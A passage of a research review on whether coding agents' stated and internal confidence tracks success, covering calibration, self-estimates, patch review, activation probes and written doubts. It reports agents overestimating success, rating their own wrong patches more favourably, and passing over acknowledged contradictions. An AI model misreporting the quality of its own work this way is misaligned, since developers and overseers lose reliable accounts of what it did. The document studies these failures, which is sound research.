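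Two further experiments bear on whether these figures are usable in practice. In one, the researchers showed GPT-3.5 five earlier completions, marked as correct or incorrect, before asking about a new one. Randomly chosen examples didn't help. Examples similar to the new case raised the skill score from −0.15 to 0.08, and rescaling raised it to 0.15, the best result on line completion. In the other, they fitted a curve to one task and used it on another. This did little harm between the two sets of function-writing problems. But when they applied a curve fitted to line completion to function writing, the average skill score fell from 0.12 to −1.28 and ECE rose from 0.08 to 0.54. A correction learned on one kind of work can therefore make confidence estimates worse on another, which is a problem for coding agents because they switch between kinds of work all the time.

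### What later studies changed

In 2025 and 2026, researchers looked for better raw confidence scores to rescale, often by asking which part of the code is wrong. Gros and Devanbu collected solutions written by GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B to up to 1,775 programming problems. They had stronger models repair the failed solutions with as few changes as possible, and labelled a line wrong if the repair changed it. They then compared ways of predicting which lines the repair would leave unchanged, including probes. The table gives the results for GPT-4o. Its activations were not available, so the probe used a Qwen model's activations as that model processed GPT-4o's code. The last column covers only RepoCod, a set of functions from popular GitHub projects, where GPT-4o solved 24% of the problems.

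| Source of confidence | AUROC | Skill before scaling | Skill after scaling | ECE after scaling | Skill after scaling, RepoCod only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Token probability** | 0.61 | −0.34 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| **Agreement among samples** | 0.72 | −0.13 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| **Stated confidence** | 0.75 | −0.18 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| **Probe** | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

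Token probability ranks best by ECE but has the lowest skill score overall. The last column is more worrying for coding agents, because stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.94 on the self-contained exercises in HumanEval+ but only 0.63 on RepoCod. The probe tested on RepoCod was trained only on the other datasets, so its poor result may partly reflect unfamiliar material. Agreement among samples held up best on the most realistic code, which makes the extra computation easier to justify.

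In April 2026, Lin and colleagues revisited program repair, where the 2024 study had found almost no usable signal. They argued that a fix copies most of its code unchanged, so averaging token probabilities hides the few tokens that matter, and they proposed using the lowest token probability instead. They tested 14 open models on 777 bugs, counting a fix as correct only if it exactly matched the reference. After Platt scaling, the averages and length-corrected products all fell within one to three of ten confidence bins, while the lowest probability covered five to nine. For Llama 3.1 8B, the lowest probability had a Brier score of 0.16, compared with 0.21 for the average and about 0.22 for always predicting the base rate.

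That is a real improvement on the 2024 result, because the larger repair set in that study also used exact match. But it may not be much evidence about whether a fix works. On security repairs, when the label was whether the code checker accepted the fix, the same model's Brier score was 0.23 with the lowest probability, only slightly better than the 0.24 with the base rate. The lowest probability seems to be good at finding where a model might have written something else, which isn't necessarily a mistake, because several different fixes can be right.

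Lin and colleagues also fitted a separate Platt curve to each cluster of similar tasks, which reduced calibration error further, mainly for edits that responded to reviewers' comments. Because separate curves take the type of task into account, they can reorder attempts from different clusters and so change AUROC, which a single curve cannot do.

Other recent results suggest that rescaling remains unreliable. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) tested several methods on models that classify existing code as defective or not, which is easier to score than code generation. The best method varied from model to model, and for a DeepSeek model even the best one doubled the calibration error, from 4 to 8. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026), which studied general tasks rather than code, found that models were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident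 on the easiest. A single rescaling curve fitted mostly to easy tasks would therefore tend to correct too little on hard ones.

These code studies leave out the models that developers now use. Gros and Devanbu say their models were not quite at the frontier even in 2025, and Lin and colleagues needed open models because their method uses token probabilities. All of the studies also score a single answer produced in one go.

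### From one answer to a whole run

A coding agent may take dozens of steps before it submits anything, and most of the methods above are hard to apply to such long runs. The product of thousands of token probabilities is practically zero for every run. Command outputs and error messages often determine whether a run succeeds, but they have no token probabilities because the model didn't write them. Labels for individual steps are also scarce, because hidden tests grade only the final patch. A failed run may contain thirty sensible steps and one fatal one, and the tests don't show which step was fatal.

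It is tempting to estimate the confidence of each step and multiply. If an agent takes twenty steps, each with a 95% chance of being right, and all of them must be right, then

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

For an overall success rate of 80%, each step would need an almost 99% chance of success. This calculation explains why an agent that rarely makes a mistake can still fail often, but it wrongly assumes that the steps are independent.

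Suppose every step in a twenty-step run depends on the same reading of the specification, which has a 95% chance of being correct. The steps are then either all right or all wrong, so each step has a 95% chance of being right, and so does the whole run. Now suppose instead that every run contains exactly one bad step, equally likely to be any of the twenty. Each step is again right 95% of the time, but no run ever succeeds. If we know only that each step is right 95% of the time, and not how the errors are related, the chance of a flawless run could be anywhere from 0 to 95%.

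A run can succeed even if the agent makes mistakes, as long as it repairs them. If the agent catches and repairs four out of five, an error rate of 5% per step falls to 1%, and a run of twenty independent steps succeeds 82% of the time. The chance of success therefore depends heavily on whether the agent recognises its mistakes, which is the ability researchers want to study using the confidence figures.

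In the thesis proposal, Mao sets out a way to carry confidence from one step to the next, which for agents is still only a plan. The confidence at step t would be

cₜ = δrₜ + (1 − δ)cₜ₋₁γₜ₋₁

where rₜ is a raw score from the token probabilities in the agent's reasoning at that step, cₜ₋₁ is the confidence carried over, and δ sets how much weight the new score gets. The factor γₜ₋₁ shrinks the old confidence when the last tool result was a surprise. To calculate it, the system estimates in advance how likely the agent thinks each broad kind of result is, such as success, an error or an empty response. If there is one observed category, γ equals the probability that the agent gave to it.

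With δ = 0.4 and both the old confidence and the new raw score at 0.9, the new confidence is 0.79 if the agent gave an 80% chance to the kind of result that came back. If it gave that result only a 10% chance, confidence drops to 0.41. This adjustment would help an agent whose command fails unexpectedly. It would do little in the invoice case, where the agent expects its test to pass and it does.

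The formula doesn't yield a calibrated probability by itself. If every raw score is 0.9 and the agent had considered every result 80% likely, confidence settles at 0.69 even though nothing has gone wrong. The output would need rescaling against the outcomes of real runs, and that rescaling would have all the problems of transfer between tasks.

Mao also argues that the shape of the confidence curve matters more than its average, and illustrates this with two seven-step runs. In the successful run, confidence stays between 0.88 and 0.97 and averages 0.93. In the failed run, it falls from 0.95 to 0.61 at the fourth step and recovers at once, so it still averages 0.88. An alarm that goes off when confidence falls by more than 0.25 in one step would catch the failed run. But an agent that hits an error, understands it and fixes it might produce the same dip, and two chosen examples can't show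 which case is more common.

The calibration results so far come from written reasoning without tools. With Qwen3-8B, the method that Mao wants to extend had an expected calibration error of 3.6% on a set of maths exam questions, compared with 10.1% for the best alternative. Mao plans to turn to a large set of recorded software engineering runs only in the final semester of the project.

It is simpler to ask the model for one probability that covers the whole run, as Kaddour and colleagues do with P(IS). Researchers can check that figure directly against hidden tests, without deciding how to combine the model's confidence in each step. The model's estimate then has to account for which steps depend on each other and which mistakes it is likely to repair.

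## Whether agents' own estimates track their success

Barkan and colleagues (December 2025) and Kaddour and colleagues (February 2026) asked coding agents for a single probability that a whole task would succeed, then checked it against tests. In both studies, the estimates were far too high on average. The results are less clear on whether agents can tell successes from failures, and the two studies seem to contradict each other about how confidence changes during a run.

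### Before the work starts

Barkan and colleagues began with 1,140 single-step Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. They showed each task to models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, told them not to solve it, and asked how likely they would be to solve it in one attempt. The prompt warned that a wrong prediction of success could lead to "a very costly mistake". The models attempted the tasks separately. The researchers turned off hidden reasoning because a reasoning model could otherwise solve the task before making its prediction.

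Every model overestimated its success rate, although most gave somewhat higher estimates for the tasks they went on to solve. More capable Claude models were less overconfident than weaker ones, but Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

Kaddour and colleagues tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 longer and harder tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro. The tasks needed changes to 107 lines in four files on average. A second instance of the same model, called the assessor and given its own instructions, estimated the agent's chance of success. Before the work began, the assessor could read the task and the repository but could not run or change any code.

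This design tests how well a model can judge another copy's chances of success. It doesn't test what the working agent would have said about its own progress, and it can't show whether that agent began to doubt its progress without being asked.

The table gives the average estimate at each stage, with the AUROC in brackets.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tasks actually solved** | 35% | 22% | 27% |
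| **Before the work** | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| **A quarter of the way through** | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| **Halfway** | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| **Three quarters** | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| **Finished patch, standard review** | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| **Finished patch, told to find bugs** | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |

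Gemini's assessor put the chance of success at 99% on average before any work had begun, which left almost no room to separate easy tasks from hard ones. The other two assessors did slightly better than guessing, but the uncertainty is large because there were only 100 tasks. GPT's assessor scored 0.62 (95% interval 0.50 to 0.75) and Claude's scored 0.64 (0.49 to 0.78).

Asking several models doesn't solve the problem. Before work began, all three assessors predicted the same outcome on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

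In October 2026, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (*Blind Spots*) asked three models to predict their success at command-line tasks from the descriptions alone. On two benchmarks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success by 13 and 15 percentage points, Tmax-9B by 22 and 24, and Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted 88% success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

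Comparing GLM-5.2's small gap with the 35 points for GPT-5.2-Codex makes GLM-5.2 look better than it should. GLM-5.2 solved 73% of the tasks on the easier benchmark, so it could have overestimated its success there by at most 27 points, while GPT-5.2-Codex could have overestimated by up to 65.

### Jobs that pay or cost a dollar

An overestimate matters most when an agent acts on it. In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models nine of the one-dollar jobs in a row. For each one, the model estimated its chance of success and accepted or declined the job. The researchers kept earlier jobs and their results in the conversation, and told the model in the prompt to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

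Half the jobs came from tasks that all the original models had solved, and half from tasks they had all failed. An agent that accepted every job would therefore earn nothing on average, while one with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per job offered.

Models responded to failure very differently. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half the jobs by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting jobs and roughly broke even. No model lowered its average estimate of its chance of success to 50%, even after failing half the tasks it had tried.

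Sonnet 3.5's AUROC did not improve as its profits rose. Greater caution can make a model's existing estimates more useful without making them more accurate. Suppose a model estimates a 95% chance of success on jobs it can do and 80% on jobs it can't. If it accepts anything above 50%, it takes every job and earns nothing. If experience teaches it to decline anything below 90%, it earns the maximum, although its estimates are unchanged. Real estimates for the two kinds of job overlap far more than in this example.

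To reach their conclusion that the models chose roughly rationally given their estimates, Barkan and colleagues grouped the decisions by the model's profit so far, w, and found the threshold p that best separated accepted jobs from declined ones. The models stuck to these thresholds quite consistently. At the threshold a rational agent should be indifferent between accepting and declining, so

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

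where u(w) is the value the agent places on having w dollars. An agent that cares only about average profit has a threshold of 50%. A threshold of 80% means that losing a dollar matters four times as much as gaining one. Most models behaved as if losses mattered more than gains.

The researchers also checked that u rises with profit, as it should for a rational agent. That check adds little, because the equation produces a rising u for any threshold between 0 and 100%. The models' consistent use of their thresholds is more useful evidence, though it may partly reflect the format. Each model wrote its estimate and decision in the same short reply, so it could have made the decision match the estimate.

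### During the run

Kaddour and colleagues showed an assessor the trajectory so far at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each run. Its estimates of success fell in 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's. If the estimates had fallen mainly in runs that were about to fail, a harness could have used them to decide when to stop early or call a person.

But the estimates fell about as much in runs that went on to succeed. Claude's fell slightly more in successful runs (46 points) than in failing ones (38 points). A harness that stopped Claude's runs after a large drop would therefore probably have stopped at least as large a share of successful runs as of failing runs. Gemini's AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, but the size of the drop in its estimates had no significant relationship with the outcome.

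In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues ran ten model configurations from OpenAI and Anthropic on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, allowing up to 70 tool calls per task. After every call, they asked the agent to estimate its chance of success. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. GPT-4o was the only model that became substantially less overconfident.

The Sonnet models' ability to separate successes from failures improved early and then declined. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve and more slowly on tasks they would fail, so the gap between the two widened and then closed. Several Sonnet models separated successes from failures better again when asked to reflect after submitting. Models that could reason before answering did no better than those that couldn't.

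So Claude's confidence fell during the run in one study and rose in the other. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain this:

- **Who gave the estimate.** Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate assessor. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent that had chosen the approach and was still pursuing it.
- **The prompt.** The assessor had to consider whether the approach was sound and whether there were signs of confusion. The working agent simply had to estimate its chance of success, after reading that 70 calls were more than it strictly needed.
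- **The tasks.** SWE-bench Pro is much harder. According to *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, the median reference fix changes 94 lines there and only 7 in SWE-bench Verified.
- **The models.** Kaddour and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, while the rising pattern comes from Sonnet models up to 4.5.
- **Runs that had ended.** When an agent submitted early, Barkan and colleagues carried its last estimate forward, so their later averages include finished work. The assessors only saw work in progress.

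Neither study varied these factors one at a time. The choice of Claude model probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because OpenAI's models show a similar contrast. The assessor's estimates fell for GPT-5.2-Codex, but most of the OpenAI models in the other study did not become much less overconfident as they worked.

*Last Step Matters* (2026) suggests a reason why estimates made during a run predict so little. It tested five models on long tasks, though not specifically on coding, and found that agents often switch from one line of search to another. Stated confidence was much more predictive after the last switch. An earlier estimate may describe an approach the agent is about to drop. Nobody can know during the run which switch will be the last.

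### Reviewing the finished patch

Once the work was done, Kaddour and colleagues gave an assessor the patch and let it explore the changed repository. For all three models, the AUROC was slightly lower than before the work began, although the differences are well within the margin of error. Claude's assessors put the chance of success at 17% when they saw three quarters of a run, but at 61% when they saw the finished patch. The researchers suggest that a plausible patch anchors the assessor, which then looks for reasons to approve it.

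They also tried telling the assessor to look for bugs before giving its estimate. This lowered the average estimate by 12 to 15 points. The share of failing patches that received an estimate of at least 70% fell from 72% to 45%. The cost per patch rose from $0.23 to $0.52.

For GPT-5.2-Codex, the prompt improved calibration but not discrimination. Its estimates fell by 11 points for patches that passed and 12 for patches that failed, so subtracting a constant from every estimate would have had nearly the same effect. Platt scaling brought the estimates even closer to the true average.

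Kaddour and colleagues don't say whether they tested that rescaling on patches they hadn't used to fit it. If they used the same patches for both, the near-perfect calibration error of 0.01 is unsurprising. Either way, the original estimates barely separated good patches from bad, so the rescaling probably left nearly every estimate close to 35%.

The bug-finding prompt may have helped the other models more. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failing patches and 5 on passing ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8, but the difference between failing and passing patches is not statistically significant for either model. Claude's AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64, which only matched its assessor's score before any patch existed.

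Always predicting the base rate would have scored better than any of these estimates, with a Brier score of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. The best scores in the study, all from the bug-finding prompt, were 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26.

The models in that study are several generations old, but newer ones have not clearly done better at review. In late 2026, *BOBA* had ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, accept or reject finished code. Each wrong implementation was paired with a correct one that the same model wrote for the same request, so a reviewer couldn't succeed just by recognising hard tasks. Reviewers could write and run tests.

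Opus 5.5 did best, but it still accepted 77% of the wrong implementations and rejected 8% of the correct ones. GPT-6 Astra was stricter, but it rejected wrong and correct implementations at almost the same rate, 60% and 58%. Treating these verdicts as confidence scores of 0 and 1 gives an AUROC of about 0.58 for Opus 5.5 and 0.5 for Astra.

This was a particularly hard test, because an agent had already submitted each wrong implementation as complete, so the reviewers never saw the mistakes that agents had caught themselves. *Blind Spots* gives a more favourable result for a different kind of review. Suvarna and colleagues had GLM-5.2 read 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each task and choose the most promising. It chose a successful attempt 65% of the time, compared with 42% for a random choice. The records included error messages and test output, and a small model's failures may be easier to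 spot, but the result shows that models can sometimes tell good attempts from bad ones at the same task.

### When the patch is the model's own

Developers usually ask a coding agent to check its work in the same conversation where it wrote the code. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (March 2026), Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues tested whether this affects the agent's verdict and reported results for ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

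In the code-correctness test, models wrote patches for SWE-bench issues in one pass and rated, on a ten-point scale, how likely the patches were to be correct. In the baseline, the model rated the patch in a new conversation, where it appeared in the user's message. In the other versions, the model rated the patch in the same response that produced it, or in its next turn.

Models rated the same patch more favourably when it appeared as their own earlier output. In the comparison reported in most detail, which involves GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, the AUROC, a measure of how well the ratings separated correct patches from incorrect ones, was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 in the next turn and 0.89 in the same response. It fell because ratings rose more for incorrect patches than for correct ones. The AUROC stayed at 0.99 when a model rated another model's patches in the same formats.

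Telling a model that it had written a patch made little difference. In a related test on insecure code, changing the stated author typically moved the average rating by less than half a point out of ten. The bias came from the patch's position in the conversation, so a developer can avoid it by moving the patch to a new conversation. Letting the model reason more did not consistently reduce the bias.

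The baseline of 0.99 is far above any result in the other studies and shouldn't be taken as typical. The models wrote these patches without running tests, so the failures may have been easier to see. The drop between formats is more informative because the ratings in both formats are of the same patches.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly interprets overconfidence in other agent tasks as a result of agents' tendency to justify actions they have committed to. This tendency could also help explain why confidence rose when Barkan and colleagues questioned working agents. It can't explain the overconfidence that Kaddour and colleagues found, because their assessors always worked in a separate context.

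Kaddour and colleagues also tested whether models prefer code from their own family even when they review it separately. On a sample of 25, GPT gave its own patches a 74% chance of passing on average and Gemini's 51%, but Gemini gave its own patches 72% and GPT's 91%. Both judges favoured GPT's patches, which did pass more often across the full set of tasks. The researchers didn't test Claude as a judge. The estimates were too high for both models' patches, so self-preference can't be the main cause of the overestimates.

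Other studies disagree about how strong such a preference is. In *BOBA*, GPT-5.6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6 Astra accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of other models', even though nothing identified the author. They also rejected far fewer of their own correct implementations than of other models'. One plausible reason is that a model interprets the request the same way when reviewing its code as when writing it, and so repeats any misreading. *Style, Not Self* (2026) found another possible cause on short coding problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 often chose its own solutions because they included documentation, and it also favoured documented code when judging two other models. After the researchers removed such style differences, they found no significant self-preference.

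### What poor estimates can show

The job experiment supports the basic version of the missing-estimate explanation, in which overestimates lead agents to accept work they should decline.

The evidence is mixed for the stronger claim that agents' estimates are no lower for failures than for successes. The claim is closest to true when models review finished patches that look plausible. Before starting a task, most models can predict whether they will succeed somewhat better than chance, but this may only mean that they can recognise a hard task, which wouldn't help an agent notice that a particular attempt has gone wrong.

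A model can also give a poor estimate when it has the information for a better one. In the experiments by Khullar and colleagues, models were worse at telling good patches from bad ones in the conversation where they had written them than when they saw the same patches in a new conversation. Likewise, the agent in the invoice case might call its fix correct when asked at the end of the run, but question the 20% rate if it saw the same patch in a new conversation.

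## Whether models hold signs of failure that they do not report

Unreported signs of failure could be in a model's activations, the thousands of numbers it computes for every token in each of its layers (the successive stages of its calculation). Activations might differ between good and bad code even when the model's stated confidence does not. A model can also express a doubt in its reasoning and leave it out of its report. If the unused-signal explanation is right, researchers should find signs of failure in either the activations or the reasoning.

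### How a probe is built and tested

A probe for code correctness needs examples with known answers. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, made theirs in five steps:

1. They collected programming tasks, each with one program that passes the tests and one that fails.
2. They put a task and one of its programs into a prompt, without saying whether the program was correct. They ran the model over the prompt but didn't let it reply, and recorded the activations at the last token, by which point the model has processed everything before it.
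3. For each pair, they subtracted one program's activations from the other's. In each layer, they then found the direction along which these differences vary most.
4. They tried each layer's direction on new pairs and kept the layer that best separated passing programs from failing ones.
5. They scored unseen programs by how far their activations point along the chosen direction.

A simpler way to find a direction is to subtract averages. Suppose a model had only two activations per token, averaging (3, 1) for correct programs and (1, 2) for incorrect ones. The direction is the difference, (2, −1). A new program with activations (4, 2) scores 2 × 4 − 1 × 2 = 6, and one with (2, 3) scores 2 × 2 − 1 × 3 = 1, so the probe ranks the first higher. Other researchers use logistic regression, which learns the weights from labelled examples and converts the weighted sum to a probability using the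 same S-shaped curve as Platt scaling.

Researchers keep probes this simple because a more powerful classifier might learn to judge code by itself, and its success would then be weak evidence about the model. They also test probes on tasks the probes have not seen. As a check, some retrain the probe on shuffled labels, which should lower its score to chance level.

### Reading correctness from finished code

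In December 2025, Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Mistral, Qwen2.5-Coder, OpenCoder and CodeLlama. Each model had to pick the correct program from a set of four, made up of the benchmark's reference solution and three failed attempts by other language models. The test used 151 tasks from HumanEval and 457 harder ones from BigCodeBench. The table gives the range across the four models. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

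| Basis for the choice | HumanEval | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| **Token probability** | 21–37% | 5–6% |
| **Stated confidence (better of two prompts)** | 7–41% | 25–41% |
| **Probe** | 41–61% | 50–56% |

The probe did better than both other measures for every model, though it was trained on only about 15 pairs of programs from HumanEval or 46 from BigCodeBench. One task was to add up the odd numbers in even positions of a list. CodeLlama gave a higher probability to a program that used the odd positions than to the correct one, and its stated confidence didn't favour the correct program either.

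The 5–6% is far below chance. The models nearly always assigned a higher probability to some failed attempt than to the reference solution, so the reference solutions must differ from the failed attempts in more than correctness. Language models wrote all the failed attempts but none of the correct programs, so a probe could score well by recognising where the code came from.

A second experiment is less open to this objection, because the candidates were several attempts by the same model. On BigCodeBench, choosing among them with the probe raised the pass rate by a relative 51% over the model's direct answer. But choosing at random raised it by 32.5%, so the probe's advantage over a random choice was only about 14%.

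*On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, August 2026) tested 576 combinations of settings, models and data, using the same four models and two benchmarks. No single way of building the probe was best. One method picked the right answer 71% to 77% of the time on BigCodeBench when it averaged the activations over the whole program, and 48% to 54% of the time when it used the last token. On HumanEval, the last token worked better.

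The probe's accuracy also depended on the data used to fit it. On BigCodeBench, average accuracy was 52% when the probe was fitted on other BigCodeBench tasks, 35% when it was fitted on a set of beginners' problems, and 22% when it was fitted on tasks written by a language model. A team using such a probe on its own repository would therefore probably need labelled examples from that repository.

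To isolate what makes code wrong, the same study paired correct programs with copies that each contained one small fault, such as a minus sign in place of a plus. A probe fitted to these pairs distinguished the correct version from the faulty one in 83.3% of new BigCodeBench pairs of the same kind. When it had to choose among the original four candidates, it was right only 19.6% of the time, compared with 56.7% for probes fitted to ordinary failed attempts. On HumanEval the drop was much smaller, from 52.8% to 47.6%.

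Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues conclude that telling a program from a slightly broken copy is a different ability from judging independent attempts. The result would also be expected if the original probes partly recognised the source of the code, because both programs in a single-fault pair come from the same source. The experiment didn't test this directly, and artificial faults may not resemble the mistakes that models make. Still, these results make it hard to maintain that a model has one general signal for "this code is wrong".

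### Before and during the work

The probes above work on code that already exists. For *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) ran Qwen3-4B on 444 LiveCodeBench tasks in June 2026 and recorded its activations at the last token of each task description, before the model had written anything. A probe on these activations predicted, with an AUROC of 0.88, whether the model's first attempt would pass the tests.

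Part of the probe's performance may come from recognising hard tasks. The length of the task description alone gave an AUROC of 0.66. When Di Cicco used a linear fit to remove whatever length could explain from each activation, the probe still reached 0.84. However, length is only a rough measure of difficulty, and the set mixed easy, medium and hard problems. Each task also had only one first attempt, so the result can't show whether the model holds a sign that a particular attempt will go wrong.

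Recognising a hopeless task in advance would still be useful. Qwen3-4B failed 266 of the tasks on its first attempt and solved only 20 of them in up to four more. A harness that could reliably detect such tasks early could skip most of those retries or send the tasks to a stronger model.

In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) extended probing to coding agents at work. In July 2026, they recorded 22,714 runs by agents using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2 on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. After each edit, they checked whether the code parsed, passed all the tests, failed fewer tests than at the start, or broke a test that had passed before. They then trained a separate probe to predict each property from the model's activations.

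Probes predicted passing all the tests with an AUROC of up to 0.83 for Qwen and 0.73 for Laguna, compared with 0.50 for probes trained on shuffled labels. The signal was strongest in the middle layers. Probes trained on one benchmark and applied to the other had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.78 for the two measures of correctness, so they were not simply fitted to the details of one set of tasks.

These figures probably overstate how well the activations separate a good patch from a bad one. Before the first edit, the code always fails the tests for the reported bug, so every example of passing code comes from after an edit. A probe that detected only whether the agent had edited anything yet would score above 0.5. Shuffling the labels doesn't rule this out, because it also breaks the link between passing the tests and having made an edit.

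Silva and colleagues also trained probes to predict the state of the code several steps ahead. For Laguna, the AUROC for passing all the tests fell from 0.77 at the current step to about 0.55 at 25 steps ahead on SWE-bench Verified, and from 0.82 to about 0.65 on SWE-bench Pro. At 50 steps ahead, it was still about 0.52 on Verified and 0.60 on Pro. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the model represents edits it hasn't yet made.

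The probe may instead be detecting that a task is easy, which would let it predict success at any distance and explain why the scores level off instead of falling to 0.5. The typical run also contains only two edits, so the code may well be unchanged 25 steps later. A stricter test would compare successful and failed runs of the same task, and the data includes up to ten runs per task.

Neither Di Cicco nor Silva and colleagues compared their probes with the models' stated confidence, so their results show that the activations contain information about success, but not whether the models would have reported it if asked.

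### When probes and stated confidence disagree

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (August 2026), Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk made that comparison with arithmetic instead of code. They gave small Qwen and Llama models problems with two to four steps, each building on the last. In some problems, they replaced the model's earlier answer with a wrong one, as if it had said that 12 × 5 is 61, and had the model continue.

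A probe detected whether the earlier answer was wrong with an AUROC of at least 0.98 for every model. Its AUROC was still above 0.91 on kinds of error absent from its training data, such as answers that were off by one. When the standard models weren't asked for a confidence score, they expressed no doubt in any of the 258 runs the researchers examined for each. When asked for a score from 0 to 10, the models almost always gave 0 or 10, and their answers were wrong about equally often at both scores.

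The probe detects a signal close to a sense of confusion, but that signal didn't predict the outcome. When Goel and colleagues used the same probe to predict whether the planted error would make the final answer wrong, the AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53, which is about chance.

The result shows that detecting an error and predicting failure are different tasks, but the activations may still contain information about failure. The probe was trained to detect planted errors, and one trained on failures might have done better. The models were also weak, solving only 23% to 31% of the problems even without a planted error. Unlike these models, a coding agent can run its program and may recover from an early mistake.

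### Whether the model can use what a probe reads

The main objection to all this research is that an outside classifier, or probe, may extract information that the model can't use. The probe learns from labels that the model doesn't have while working. After the model reads a program, its activations encode the program's length, style and libraries, among other things. A probe can learn which combination of these usually goes with failing tests, even if no later part of the model combines them that way. On this view, a probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model "knows" its code is wrong.

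Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured a gap of this kind in *From Brewing into Resolution*. In June of that year, they gave Qwen2.5-Coder-7B short Python programs whose output was a single digit, and trained a probe at each layer to read the correct digit from the activations. To test whether the model could use the same activations, they copied the activations into a second run that contained the question but not the program, and let the remaining layers finish the calculation.

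On average, the probe could read the answer 10.7 layers (about 38% of the model's depth) before the model's own layers could produce it from the copied activations. In some cases the model's layers never produced the answer, although the probe had found it. The experiment concerns what a program outputs, not whether a patch is right, but it shows that a successful probe is weak evidence that the model can act on the same information.

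Steering would test this more directly. Researchers add some multiple of the probe's direction to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

where h is the original set of activations, v is the direction and α sets the strength and sign of the push. Suppose a model reviews a fixed patch, and researchers push its activations towards "incorrect". If it then rejects the patch more often than after an equally strong push in a random direction, its later layers respond to what the probe reads. The patch has to stay fixed, because steering an agent while it writes might change the quality of the code instead of its judgement.

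Removing the direction that the probe found would test whether the model already relies on it. If the model then became worse at telling good patches from bad ones, the information was contributing to its verdicts. If nothing changed, the model may ignore that direction or have the same information in another form. Researchers could also train the model to state its confidence more accurately. If its stated confidence then matched the probe on new kinds of task, the information would at least be usable after training.

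Silva and colleagues acknowledge that their probes don't show whether agents use the information, and they leave steering to future work. They cite earlier experiments by Tahimic and Cheng (2025), who found a direction that a model needs to generate correct code. Those experiments don't show whether a model can use such a direction to recognise and report that its code is wrong.

Goel and colleagues changed the text instead of the activations. One of their methods made the model redo the previous step when their probe raised an alarm, then continue from the new answer. The alarm rate fell from at least 96% to between 32% and 39%, but accuracy did not improve by a similar amount. The signal the probe detected was therefore probably not the main reason for the wrong answers.

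### Doubts that agents write down and pass over

Part of the objection does not apply to written reasoning, because a doubt the model has written down is in its context and can influence everything it writes next. In *Strained Coherence*, Pandya, Zhang and Lyu (2026) studied agents that explicitly acknowledge a conflict and then act without resolving it. They count a conflict as resolved if the agent gathers information that could settle it, argues for one side, or changes its plan to account for both sides.

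In one failed run, an agent had to work out from data which variables influence which others, and the instructions said that nothing influences the variable U. The agent's analysis produced six causal arrows, two of which pointed to U. The agent wrote that this contradicted the instructions, then reversed the two arrows without considering whether the contradiction came from too little data or from a hidden cause that the analysis had missed.

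In June 2026, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read 44 complete runs by agents using Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. Sonnet flagged 16 runs as showing this pattern. Of those, 15 failed, compared with 13 of the 28 others, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003). Sonnet's instructions included examples from three of these runs, but leaving those three out changed the result little.

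It is less clear whether the runs Sonnet flagged contain the pattern that Pandya and colleagues defined. They showed that the flags correlate with failure, but did not check them against human judgements. That judgement can be hard, as in the case of the reversed arrows. The new diagram did satisfy the instructions, and some readers might call that a resolution. Sonnet gave this flag a confidence of 3 out of 5.

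Counting words such as "however", "wait" and "contradicts" worked about as well as Sonnet did. The runs with the most such words failed 90% of the time and the others 39%, a slightly larger gap than Sonnet's. When each method flagged 16 runs, 15 of Sonnet's and 14 of the word count's had failed. Hard tasks may lead agents both to write more about problems and to fail more often. Unlike the word count, Sonnet's flags quote the doubt and the action that followed, which gives a person something specific to check.

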